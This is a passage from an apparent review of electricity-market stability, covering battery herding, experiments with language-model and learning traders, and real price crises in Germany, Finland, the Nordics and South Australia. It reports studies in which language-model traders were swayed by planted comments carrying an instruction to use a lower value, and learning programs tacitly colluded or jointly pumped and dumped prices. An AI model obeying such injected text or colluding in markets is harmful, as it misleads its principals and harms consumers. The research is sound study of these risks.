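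The size of the charging peak follows from simple geometry. Suppose that national demand, after subtracting wind and solar power, falls steadily to a low point at night and then rises again, by $r$ gigawatts per hour on each side. The batteries fill this V-shaped dip up to a flat level, $D$ gigawatts above the lowest point. The filled area is a triangle with height $D$ and width $2D/r$, and it must equal the energy $E$ that the batteries take in:

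$$\frac{D^2}{r} = E, \qquad D = \sqrt{rE}.$$

For a December night with $r = 3.9$ and $E = 76$ gigawatt-hours, $D$ is about 17 gigawatts, or 91 kW for each of 190,000 local grids. Other demand at that hour is 68 kW per grid, so the total of 159 kW stays below the old evening peak of 169 kW. If the 50 batteries on each grid all charged at full power, they alone would draw 200 kW.

If only half of the grids had batteries, still with 50 on each, $E$ would halve and each grid with batteries would get twice the share of the national charging. The batteries would then draw 128 kW per grid and push the total to 196 kW, well above the old peak. As with electric cars, national prices protect a local grid poorly if batteries are concentrated there.

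Hirth assumes that households know future prices perfectly and that retailers correctly anticipate what their customers will do. The second assumption conflicts with the Finnish-style model, in which retailers' forecasts always fail. Kühnlenz and colleagues doubt that better forecasting would help much, because customers choose after the retailer has committed. They also think ordinary price-dependent bids don't help, because a retailer can't use them to indicate that power a customer doesn't use at 18:00 will be needed at another hour.

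Hirth accepts part of this. Once prices are equal across several hours, identical batteries have no reason to follow the retailer's plan. If one hour is slightly cheaper, they all charge then, and if retailers anticipate this, that hour becomes the most expensive. Charging can then flip back and forth between hours. But batteries that differ enough respond more gradually, so retailers can predict them, and a retailer that controls the batteries directly can carry out its plan. Kühnlenz and colleagues similarly found that costs stayed low in their model when retailers offered the auction several possible daily patterns and made the devices follow the one the auction chose.

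### Devices that forecast and learn

Real devices vary more than those in most of these models, and many use forecasts. The variation prevents some herding, because a car owner who leaves at 5 a.m. needs a different charging schedule from one who works at home. Forecasts can help or do harm. A forecast that the price will turn in two minutes lets a battery stop in time, but if the operators of a thousand batteries buy the same forecast, the batteries may all stop together.

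Owners can also change a strategy that stops making money. *PowerMarketJax* (2026) includes a simulated local market in which 1,200 households with solar panels and batteries trade every 15 minutes. A single household that charged from 11:00 to 15:00 and discharged from 18:00 to 22:00 gained about €1.13 a day. As more households copied this schedule, their charging raised the midday price and their discharging lowered the evening price. The gain shrank and became a loss at around 210 to 240 households. In the same market, some versions of learning software stored solar power for the evening, while others sold their initial energy and kept the batteries nearly empty.

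*Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) compares learning consumers with short-sighted ones that treat the price as fixed. The learners changed their demand less from one period to the next, and prices stayed within a narrower range. This suggests that the Belgian study may exaggerate the danger by using on-off batteries. However, learners only correct mistakes that lose them money. Crowding soon led to losses in the local market, whereas the Belgian batteries stayed profitable after they began to raise the operator's costs.

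Aggregators make the outcome still harder to predict. A company with 200 MW of batteries can see its own effect on the price and hold some of them back, which the owner of a single home battery has little reason to do. But it can also change the settings of every battery in one update. Whether its software would reduce a price swing or add to it depends on its forecasts, its contracts and what rival aggregators do, and modellers have to make assumptions about all three.

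## Experiments with AI agents as traders and bidders

In most of these simulations, the devices follow rules that a researcher wrote. Other experiments let AI systems make the decisions, including language models like those people use as assistants. Most of these experiments use simulated financial markets, where it is easy to tell whether a price is right, and only a few involve electricity.

### Why shared errors don't average out

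When many traders misjudge an asset independently, some pay too much and others too little, so their mistakes mostly cancel out. Traders that run on the same or similar AI models may all be wrong in the same direction.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each trader's order into two parts. One part responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and pushes the price towards that value. The remainder covers everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend. Suppose the remainder has variance $\sigma^2$ for each of $N$ traders, and the average correlation between two traders' remainders is $\rho$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average remainder is then

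$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2.$$

Only the first term shrinks as more traders join.

To measure $\rho$, the researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and the second term was 0.010, so $\rho$ was about 0.48. Averaging 100 independent traders would cut the variance to 0.0002, but with a correlation of 0.48 it falls only to 0.0102, slightly less than the variance from averaging two independent traders.

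Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, but whether two models had the same maker made no significant difference. Buying models from several suppliers might therefore do little to reduce this correlation. However, the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so the statistical evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. Correlation also isn't always a sign of error, since two models that both react sensibly to a trend count as correlated. It hurts the market only if the shared reaction is wrong or too strong.

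In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) applied the same reasoning to automated investment advice. One company's chatbot accounts for about 80% of worldwide chatbot use. At that concentration, the views of millions of clients vary about as much as those of two independent investors, and even perfect diversity of suppliers would raise that number only to 3.5. Yet concentration did not increase market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation, which used equations rather than language models to represent the agents. Shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. The large sell-offs came from automatic risk rules that reduced many clients' holdings at once.

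This is less reassuring for electricity, where many devices moving their demand to the same hour is itself the problem.

### True and false information

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market for one asset. Its true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through, and dropped to 90 two-thirds of the way through. Some traders were copies of a single model, which received a noisy estimate of the value. The rest bought and sold at random.

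The price followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. With only AI traders, the average gap between price and true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that traded more in response to a given gap kept the price closer to the true value. Sonnet, which scores highest of the three on general tests, traded the most cautiously. These results support the economists who expect responsive traders to calm a market.

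In another version, every AI trader read eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Adding AI traders now made the price less accurate. When all the traders were AI, the average error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's. When the comments were mixed and neutral, the figure was 100% for all three.

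Part of this result follows from the experiment's design, because the comments also included an instruction to use the lower value. The outcome isn't a flash crash, which would include a quick recovery. A trader who believes the comments values an asset worth 120 at about 94 and will keep selling above that price as long as the comments continue, so a quick recovery needs buyers who don't share that belief.

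Using a mix of models would offer little protection here, because they all read the same comments. Ross and colleagues found another shared influence, unrelated to language. Their traders all started with the same amounts of cash and shares, so they reached their limits at about the same time, much as identical batteries fill up in the same hour.

### A few hundred agents and one stock

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, simulated a market with independent buyers. They first asked three language models what they would do with 300 shares in 108 situations. After a single unconfirmed report of bad news, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

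Up to 800 agents then traded for a simulated hour. Each agent followed one model's measured responses and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price was below the true value of $100, and bought more the further it fell. Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

Without agents, a false report barely moved the price. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. This rate rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300. The rates for the other two models were within 8 percentage points of these, and also reached 100% with 300 agents.

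A sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes would lower the price in this market by only 2.6%. Three hundred agents own just 90,000 shares in total, but they cause a larger fall because they all sell within four minutes, before the other traders can buy enough. In one run with 400 agents, the price dropped to about $91 and recovered within minutes.

The models differed more when the shock was a change in price. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents after a false report, after the sale of 120,000 shares, and during a crash about as deep as the one in May 2010. The last four rows are for DeepSeek agents with safeguards.

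| | False report | Large sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemini | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek, second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek, loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek, order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek, loss limit and order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

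Luna never traded on price changes alone, so it didn't deepen a crash that had started elsewhere. DeepSeek often sold after a sharp fall if its shares were worth less than it had paid, which left more agents holding shares at a loss. Gemini sometimes did the same but also bought during falls. A model's reaction to falling prices therefore greatly affected whether it deepened a crash, and a test that used only news would have missed these differences.

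All three safeguards work outside the language model. The first makes agents ignore a report until a second source confirms it, which doesn't help when they are reacting to prices. The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. The freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. It works against all three shocks but also causes false alarms. In an hour without a shock, it triggered an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents.

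The loss limit works only because it stops the agent without selling its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a rule that sold the shares at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each round of sales pushed more agents past the threshold, much as forced sales did in the crypto crash of October 2025. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs with a false report, because it compares the price with a five-minute average, which was also falling.

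These results depend on agents acting at nearly the same time. When each agent had its own decision interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did in 97%. Mixing the three models hardly helped after a false report, because all three tended to sell, but it reduced the fall in the 2010-sized crash from 17.3% to 12.8%.

Larger markets also take more agents to crash. The simulated stock is thinly traded, and a market five times as deep took about 1,500 agents to crash reliably. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the AI-run trading accounts that the US broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. The comparison is valid only if all 1,500 agents hold the same stock and follow the same model. That would be unusual for ordinary investors but less so for the customers of a single battery company.

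### AI bidders in an electricity auction

Language models have also traded electricity with one another, with less dramatic results. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated a peer-to-peer market in which ten households with spare solar power could sell it directly to ten others. Each household's agent ran on GPT-5 mini and saw its own bids and results from the last ten rounds. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest offers, and all trades took place at one price, the midpoint between the last accepted bid and the last accepted offer.

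Households that found no trading partner could buy from the utility at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour or sell to it at 10. The equilibrium price was 15 cents, but over 100 rounds the price climbed from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. Buyers' savings compared with the utility price fell from about 6 cents to 2 per kilowatt-hour, while sellers' gains rose from about 4 cents to 8.

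The price drifted steadily upward rather than crashing. The amount of power traded stayed high, and buyers had no reason to pay more than 20 cents because they could turn to the utility instead. The households had no batteries, and supply always matched demand, so the experiment left out the conditions that produced overshoot in the Belgian simulation.

Lotfi and colleagues attribute the price's upward drift to buyers' fear of missing out on a trade. Buyers would rather pay 18 cents than 20, and sellers keep learning that they can ask for a little more. But sellers would likewise rather accept 12 cents than 10, so the same argument would equally well explain a falling price. The model may bargain harder as a seller than as a buyer. With simpler learning software, which mostly repeats whichever bid has paid best so far, the price settled at about 16.5 cents.

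The language model coped much better with sudden change than the simpler software did. When the researchers raised both utility prices by 7 cents, the language model adjusted immediately, while the simpler software kept bidding to suit the old prices and missed many trades. Fast adjustment could make a market more resilient, but many agents that adjust quickly can also all move together.

### Collusion without an agreement

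Prices can also stay high because bidding programs learn not to compete, which economists call tacit collusion when the firms have no agreement. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, looked for this behavior in a simulated grid with four generators. Each generator used reinforcement learning, in which software finds profitable actions by trial and error. None of the programs was a language model.

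The researchers trained the generators in 18 versions of the market, with different demand, costs and limits on the power lines. They then tested three suspicious cases more closely, all with prices above the competitive level. In the main test, they forced one generator to abandon its learned strategy and bid to maximize its immediate profit. If the others had learned to collude, they should punish it by bidding lower for a while and then return to their old bids.

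This happened in two of the three cases. Demand was low in both, so the generators had more reason to compete. In the third case, the others hardly reacted and the generator kept its extra profit. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attributed the high price to market power, because congested power lines protected some generators from competition.

The evidence for collusion is weaker than a count of two out of three suggests. The researchers expected generators without a memory or an interest in future profits to compete harder, but these generators' bids did not consistently fall. The punishment did disappear, which the researchers counted as support. The programs seem to have learned to punish, but much of the high price probably came from the congested lines.

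When several generators punish a rival by cutting their bids, the result can look like a flash crash, because the price drops and later recovers without any change in fuel costs or demand. In the experiment this required a forced deviation, but a software update or a new competitor might have the same effect in a real market.

In the best-known study of AI speculators, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that learning programs could earn profits above the competitive level without communicating. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes two ways this happens. In markets with little random trading, the programs trade cautiously because an unusual price move makes the others trade aggressively as punishment. In very noisy markets, they abandon aggressive strategies after some bad luck. Both behaviors make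 the market less liquid, and low liquidity contributed to the crashes in 2010 and 2025.

A later experiment, in Dou (2026), *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, is closer to a flash crash. Its programs can plan several steps ahead. When many traders in a market buy because the price is rising, the programs learn to buy together, let those traders push the price higher, and then sell together. Goldstein (2026) calls the result a "crash-like reversal". Each program learns its part from past prices, without receiving the plan from another program.

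In electricity, such a bubble is possible in intraday trading, because traders can buy power for 18:00 during the afternoon and resell it before delivery. Trend-followers may exist there too, as completed trades in the Dutch intraday market tended to trigger new orders on the same side. A bubble in the imbalance price would be harder to sustain, because speculators would have to deliver or consume real power.

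### How far the results carry over

Goldstein argues that experiments like these are better evidence about real markets than experiments on people, because an algorithm cannot detect whether it is in a laboratory. That may be true of simple learning programs, but they can still learn strategies that work only in an unrealistic market. The four generators trained for 100,000 rounds with the same demand and costs throughout. A market that sets a price every quarter-hour would take almost three years to run that many rounds, and in that time power stations would close, fuel prices would change and rivals would replace their software. A firm could train its program in a simulator first, but the firm would have to guess how its rivals behave.

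Language models may behave well in tests based on past events only because they recognise the events. When Wang and Saxena replayed a famous market hoax from 2013, Gemini often recognised it and declined to sell.

The type of AI also changes the result, so evidence about reinforcement-learning agents is a poor guide to how language models will behave, and vice versa. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund, a choice much like the one in the bank-run model. Reinforcement-learning investors all withdrew even when the fund was healthy, because a few early losses had taught them not to stay in. Language models never withdrew from a healthy fund, but their choices were hard to predict when its condition was middling.

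Some experiments use models so old or small that we can learn little from them about current products. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven tiny models, including GPT-2 from 2019, compete for places such as charging slots. When there was room for fewer than about half of them, learning and a mix of models led to more overloads than a simple baseline. The baseline agents chose at random, with odds Johnson had set to match the number of places. Setting those odds for real chargers would also require knowing that number, so the result only weakly supports Johnson's advice that seven cars sharing two charging stations should run identical cheap software. Johnson adds that larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did even worse in the same kind of game.

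Newer models still crowd onto the same resource. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, 16 agents each had one job to run on one of two servers. Server A could take six jobs per round and server B two. In one test with GPT-6 Luna, the agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose A, the ten it rejected switched to B, and the eight still waiting went back to A. Without the request counts, most of the rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

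In another test, the researchers told the agents that A was working again after a failure. All five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, left some capacity unused. With nine jobs left, for instance, every Claude Haiku 5.5 agent chose A, so six jobs finished and B went unused. An agent that picked B would have been guaranteed a place. When each agent in a group received a different number, with no instructions on how to use it, Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread their requests and finished more jobs.

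This is the most relevant evidence so far for rented computing, because the agents ran on current models and had a realistic task and no price to follow. It shows herding and wasted capacity, but no collapse. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a similar problem in a driving game, where the same warning about other drivers kept the agents on the busier road.

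Real investors may also be converging. According to *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* in The Straits Times, two New York University researchers studied nearly a million fund holdings and found that portfolios had become more alike as AI spread, especially at firms that used it most. This is a correlation, and similar portfolios don't cause a crash by themselves, but they do mean that more funds would want to sell the same things on the same day.

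Slow decisions limit what language models can do directly in electricity markets. One widely used research design for AI traders took more than four minutes per decision, while Belgium's provisional imbalance price changes every minute. An agent that slow would often react late in the quarter-hour, when overshoot was most likely in the German simulations. More plausibly, a language model would set the price thresholds for a fleet of batteries each morning, and simpler software would do the switching. The batteries would then react within seconds, and rival fleets using similar models might have similar thresholds.

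## Crashes and near misses in electricity markets

Electricity markets have already had sudden shortages and extreme prices, mostly in events that did not involve language models. Four well-documented cases come from Germany, Finland, the Nordic balancing market and South Australia. None of them caused a blackout. Many firms contributed to some of these events, while a single fault caused others.

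### Germany, June 2019: selling power that did not exist

On 6, 12 and 25 June 2019, Germany's grid operators needed more balancing reserves than they had arranged. They kept the supply going by using all their reserves for long periods, buying extra power on the market and importing electricity.

Germany had enough power stations. *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung* (2019), the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, reports that 7 gigawatts of plants and flexible loads were still available on the market on 25 June. Day-ahead prices were moderate and the network was in its normal state. The shortage arose because balance responsible parties had, in total, sold or used more power than they had bought or generated.

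The weather may partly explain the imbalances. The grid operators' first analysis, *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019), describes a fast-moving storm front that caused errors in wind forecasts on 6 and 12 June. On 12 June, the exchange EPEX also closed for maintenance from 9 to 10 a.m., while solar output was climbing, so traders could correct their errors only through direct deals. The industry association BDEW (2019) mostly blamed critical weather, whereas the government denied that renewable forecast errors had caused the imbalances. The weather does not explain 25 June well, because the grid was badly short that day even though the operators found no unusual forecast errors.

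The operators also suspected that prices were a cause. On all three days, intraday power for single quarter-hours became very expensive, at up to €1,300 per MWh, while the price for the whole hour stayed moderate. German rules kept the imbalance price above the average intraday price for the hour. *Passive balancing through intraday trading* (Koch and Maskos, 2020) points out that this did not keep it above the price of each quarter-hour. Once the operators had used 80% of their reserves, a surcharge of €100 or half the imbalance price, whichever was higher, applied, but the imbalance price could still be far below the quarter-hour price.

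Suppose the surcharge raises the imbalance price from €400 to €600 per MWh. A trader who sells 10 MWh at €1,300 per MWh and delivers nothing collects €13,000, pays €6,000 for the missing power and keeps €7,000. A trader who is already short also has no reason to buy the missing power at €1,300.

Selling power that the seller did not have may have weakened the grid operators' countermeasures. If an operator buys 100 MW on the exchange from a seller that has no power, the seller is short by another 100 MW and the grid is no better off. The purchase also pushes up the intraday price, which makes the next such sale more profitable. The operators asked for an investigation into whether the sellers had delivered the power the operators bought on those days.

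Investigators later confirmed that some firms had sold power they didn't have. In what amounted to a warning, the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2020), found that Centrica, Danske Commodities, Statkraft, Energie Vertrieb Deutschland and Optimax Energy had not managed their balances properly. It objected to forecasts that included generation the firms did not have, and to firms that based their decisions on the balance of the whole grid without considering what their own plants were producing.

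Bundesnetzagentur's *Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market in connection with imbalances* (2020) describes a separate inquiry into trading, in which the regulator searched more than 100 million pieces of data, found 21 suspicious situations and opened proceedings against three firms. In October 2021, it fined Energi Danmark €200,000 for manipulation in eight situations and Optimax €175,000 for seven, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market* (2021). Shortly before delivery, both firms had offered power that they neither had nor intended to obtain. The fines were not yet final, and the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf was to decide any appeals. No ruling on an appeal appears to have been published.

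Of the four cases, this is the closest to defection. Several firms broke the same commitment when the same price gap made this profitable, and their combined shortfall worsened the shortage. But Germany had more than a thousand balance responsible parties, and the regulator found only five in breach. It didn't state in its announcements how much of the missing power was theirs. Honest forecast errors may account for much of the shortage on the first two days.

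### When the same habit helped

Following the imbalance price had helped the German grid in earlier years. Koch and Maskos studied intraday trading from January 2016 to September 2018. Grid operators published the whole grid's balance about 11 minutes after each quarter-hour, so traders could use it in the last four minutes before the main intraday market closed, half an hour before delivery.

Koch and Maskos found that prices in those last minutes depended heavily on the latest published balance. When the grid had been short, traders bought more, which left them with a surplus if the shortage lasted. This reduced both the need for balancing energy and the number of large imbalances by up to 5%, without a critical overshoot. The traders were reacting to a figure about an hour old. In a simple feedback model, that delay could cause an overshoot, but their response was evidently small enough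 to avoid one.

Deliberate imbalances were illegal in Germany at the time, even when they helped balance the grid, but firms could still profit from them. In about 90% of the quarter-hours when the grid was short, the imbalance price was above the average intraday price, so it paid to have a surplus. In the other 10%, about 6,300 quarter-hours, a firm could do better by being short.

The study stops in September 2018 because the regulator then changed how operators chose their reserves. The operators later complained that the new method selected bids with low energy prices, which lowered the imbalance price and weakened the incentive to balance. After the old method was restored at the end of July 2019, the government observed higher imbalance prices and better discipline. Traders who follow the price can therefore steady or unsettle a grid, depending on the method used. But the evidence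 that they help comes from a market with few fast batteries, and an average over almost three years could hide a few bad hours.

### Finland, November 2023: one wrong offer

On 23 November 2023, a small Norwegian company accidentally offered to sell 5,787 MW in Finland for every hour of the next day at −€500 per MWh. The offer was about 100 times the normal size and equalled around half of Finland's expected generation. According to the Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023), a note by the Finnish government, the exchanges refused to correct the mistake. The price was −€500 per MWh for ten hours, although the whole country was below freezing and the wind was only average.

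Although the price was wrong, power stations would have had to pay €500 for each megawatt-hour they delivered at that price, so their owners had good reason to shut them down. If they had done so and the Norwegian company had abandoned its commitment, Finland would have been badly short of electricity for half the day.

The grid operator, Fingrid, therefore asked market participants to offer the displaced capacity again on the intraday market. It also asked consumers to use no more electricity than on a normal Friday (*Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices*, 2023). Generators stayed ready, and the company paid about €70–80 per MWh to buy back what it had sold by mistake. If the auction accepted its whole offer, the ten worst hours alone would have cost it about €33 million. The Finnish government noted that generators could have asked for close to the maximum of €10,000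 per MWh. At that price the company might well have defaulted.

Devices that followed the day-ahead price would have made the situation worse. At −€500 per MWh, a customer earns 50 cents for each kilowatt-hour used, so putting 40 kWh into a car would earn €20 before taxes and grid fees. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW had switched on in response, demand would have risen by 700 MW while part of the scheduled supply did not exist.

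The auction had fixed the price the day before, so the extra demand couldn't have raised it again. Any shortage would have pushed up the intraday and imbalance prices, but a charger that follows only the day-ahead price ignores both. A person could read Fingrid's appeal and leave the car unplugged. Software would have carried on charging unless somebody overrode it. (A battery that followed the imbalance price might have helped.)

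A single error caused the price crash, and a limit on the size of offers would have prevented it. The danger to the physical supply depended on how thousands of owners responded to the price. In Finland they mostly ignored it, after the grid operator had told them it was wrong.

### The Nordic balancing market: wild prices on a steadier grid

On 4 March 2025, the Nordic grid operators introduced an algorithm to select the slower balancing reserves, which control-room staff had previously chosen. It uses the operators' figures for how much each area needs, which bids are available and how much power the lines between areas can carry.

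Five days later, the price in southern Sweden and eastern Denmark fell to −€10,000 per MWh. At that price, a firm with 10 MWh too much power pays €100,000. Svenska kraftnät's *Incorrect price in the mFRR Energy Activation Market on March 9th* explains that the Swedish grid operator had reported too little capacity on a connection to western Denmark between 10:45 and 11:00. The algorithm couldn't use bids from the other side, so it activated more bids than necessary in southern Sweden and eastern Denmark. Svenska kraftnät declared the price incorrect. Shinde's *15 minute resolution in power markets* (2025) reports that a rerun with the right figure gave −€500 per MWh, at which the same firm would pay €5,000.

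The operators recalculated the payments for the whole hour but could not undo the physical activations. Suppliers whose activated bids were below the new price still received what they had bid. One wrong number from one operator caused the event, so it provides little evidence about how market participants react to one another.

Correcting that number did not end the volatility. On 23 March the price fell to −€10,000 again in three of Sweden's four price areas, which Shinde lists separately from the input error. Imbalance prices sometimes went from deeply negative to very high within minutes. According to *Nordic Electricity Market* (2025), a report by eSett, the company that settles Nordic imbalances, about 90% of quarter-hour prices in the second quarter of 2025 were still within reasonable bounds, but the highest and lowest 5% had become much more extreme. Denmark and Sweden had more periods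 with negative imbalance prices in the first half of 2025 than in all of 2024.

One reason is that the new system activates reserves in nearly every quarter-hour. Previously, many periods had no clear need for more or less power. Now a very small activation can set the price for everyone's imbalances. In June 2025, Denmark began rounding needs below 25 MW down to zero, and quarter-hours without an activation became more common there again. Other causes include tighter limits on sharing reserves between areas and bids that the algorithm skips because it can't accept only part of them.

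The volatility lasted into 2026. eSett's *Nordic Electricity Market* (2026) reports regular price spikes in all the Nordic countries in the first quarter, but fewer negative prices.

The physical grid doesn't seem to have suffered. Shinde reported fewer frequency deviations outside the desired range after the change, though the article appeared only six weeks after the launch and gives no figures. In the second quarter of 2025, the firms' own imbalances were 29% smaller than a year earlier in Denmark, slightly smaller in Norway and Finland, and about the same in Sweden. eSett thinks the volatile prices probably gave Danish firms a stronger reason to avoid imbalances.

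Quarter-hour averages can hide fast swings, as the Belgian simulation showed, but such swings should have made the frequency worse. The Nordic market also lacked a good live signal for batteries to follow. Shinde notes that the operators did not publish the local needs that determine the price and sometimes delayed the price data for manual checks. The spikes therefore look more like a result of the pricing method and thin local supply than of herding.

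Traders became more cautious because they could not predict what an imbalance would cost, and early data suggested that continuous intraday trading had declined. If this continued, firms would find it harder to correct forecast errors before delivery.

### South Australia, June 2026: batteries running out together

Australia's main electricity market sets a price every five minutes. Generators and batteries submit offers in advance but can change them shortly before delivery, which is called rebidding. The price can't exceed $20,300 per MWh (all amounts are in Australian dollars).

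Electricity prices in South Australia began to spike at 7:35 p.m. on Sunday 21 June 2026. Four five-minute prices exceeded $10,000 that evening, and ten reached the cap the next morning, according to Flow Power's *Energy market wrap June 2026* (2026). The fullest account, the Australian Energy Regulator's *Significant electricity prices April to June 2026* (2026), attributes the high prices to a combination of cold weather, hardly any wind, limited imports, depleted batteries and rebidding.

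The state's wind farms can produce 2,766 MW but averaged 85 MW over the two days, and at one point produced 3 MW. Network constraints cut imports through the larger of the two links with neighbouring Victoria. They also forced the smaller link to export about 140 MW from South Australia during the expensive half-hours on Sunday evening.

Batteries had supplied a lot of power earlier that evening. They offered an average of 759 MW in the hour before the spike and between 119 and 572 MW during the high-priced intervals. With so little wind, they had few chances to recharge cheaply overnight. On Monday morning their offers dropped from 326 MW to 1 MW, and at 8:05 a.m. they offered nothing. Five minutes later a change in the constraints let in about 200 MW more from Victoria, and prices fell.

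Only four of the 15 large batteries were discharging on Sunday evening, while two were charging, seven were idle and two were offline, according to Energy-Storage.News' *South Australia hits AU$20,300/MWh price cap twice in one evening*. The table shows five of the 15 batteries during the 2 hours and 35 minutes of extreme prices.

| Battery | Power and storage | Charge at start | Charge at end | Estimated revenue |
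|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mannum | 100 MW, 200 MWh | 21.4% | 3.2% | $151,740 |
| Torrens Island | 250 MW, 205 MWh | 16.1% | 1.4% | $107,230 |
| Hornsdale | 150 MW, 193.5 MWh | 24.6% | 12.4% | $70,810 |
| Lake Bonney | 25 MW, 52 MWh | 13.5% | 16.1% | −$14,160 |
| Templers | 111 MW, 330 MWh | 4.5% | 6.1% | −$35,410 |

### Hoarding, prudence or a bad forecast?

Large-scale hoarding seems unlikely given these charge levels. The five batteries together held about 145 MWh at the start, enough to run them at full power for about 14 minutes, and most had little charge left to withhold.

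Bad forecasting explains more. Just after 7 p.m., the official forecast for the half-hour ending at 8 p.m. was $152.90, but the actual price was $8,689. A battery owner who trusted the forecast had good reason to sell at $250 or $300 earlier in the evening. The forecasts showed Monday's high prices only in the hour before they occurred. With hindsight, the batteries should have saved more energy on Sunday, because a megawatt-hour kept until the half-hour ending at 8 a.m. on Monday was worth $20,300. Several companies used the same official forecasts to decide on their offers, so one error could mislead them all.

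Some of the withdrawals were precautionary. The Hornsdale battery's owner said the battery was approaching its lower operating limit. The Torrens Island battery had committed 108 MW to frequency reserves and needed to keep some charge to provide them.

A few rebids look like hoarding. At 7:28 p.m., the owner of the Tailem Bend battery withdrew 41 MW that it had offered at $840, because the forecast price for 8 p.m. had risen from about $153 to $361. At 8:03, after the forecast rose again, it moved 41 MW from $840 to the price cap, and five minutes later it lowered the offer to $8,800. AGL, which owns the Torrens Island battery, withdrew 150 MW at 7:52. The AER attributes this to a change in the battery's capability, but the reason recorded in its list of rebids is that the price had jumped to $3,290, against a forecast of $325.

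When an owner withdraws supply because it expects a higher price, the withdrawal raises the price and can lead others to withdraw too. The market was so tight that even small withdrawals mattered. At 7:50 p.m. it needed only 16 MW of high-priced supply, and four batteries had each withdrawn more than that. But the withdrawals mostly delayed the use of energy that was about to run out, and the owners could expect to sell it within hours. The AER says rebidding contributed to the high prices but doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the rules.

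ACER's *REMIT breach* (2025) describes a clearer case of hoarding. Energi Danmark, one of the two firms fined in Germany, hoarded cross-border transmission capacity in January 2020 and was later fined for it.

Oddly, two batteries were charging during the episode. In *Decisions look obvious after the event. They rarely are in real time* (Heynes, 2026), Sahand Karimi, who runs a company that sells battery-trading software, explains how this can happen. An owner who wants to be ready for a later price spike may offer to buy power at almost any price. If the spike comes early, the market accepts the offer and the battery charges at $20,300. Alternatively, the battery may still be following its instruction from the previous five minutes. One battery charged at 95 MW during an interval when the price was at the cap. It must have been Templers, because Lake Bonney can charge at only 25 MW. In several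 intervals that evening, less than 95 MW of high-priced supply was needed, so charging at the wrong time can do as much damage as refusing to sell.

Like the batteries, two gas power stations raised their prices. At 6:18 on Monday morning, AGL moved 155 MW of their capacity from at most $138 to $20,300, after the forecast of available generation changed. Between 7:05 and 7:15, the market needed 30 to 90 MW of high-priced supply, so AGL's decision alone may have been enough to cause those spikes.

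Collective behaviour contributed to the episode, because many batteries emptied at about the same time and several owners reacted to the same forecasts. But the weak wind and the import limits were real, so a high price was largely justified. The operator's projections showed possible reserve shortfalls on Monday, but none occurred.

Better preparation doesn't fully solve the problem. In January 2026, the same fleet was about 90% charged when four hours of prices above AU$1,000/MWh began, and it rationed its energy, according to Energy-Storage.News' *South Australia battery storage captures 4-hour AU$1,000/MWh price event*. Much of the fleet still ran down before the high prices ended. The consultant Allan O'Neil calculated that the fleet could run at full power for just under an hour and a half.

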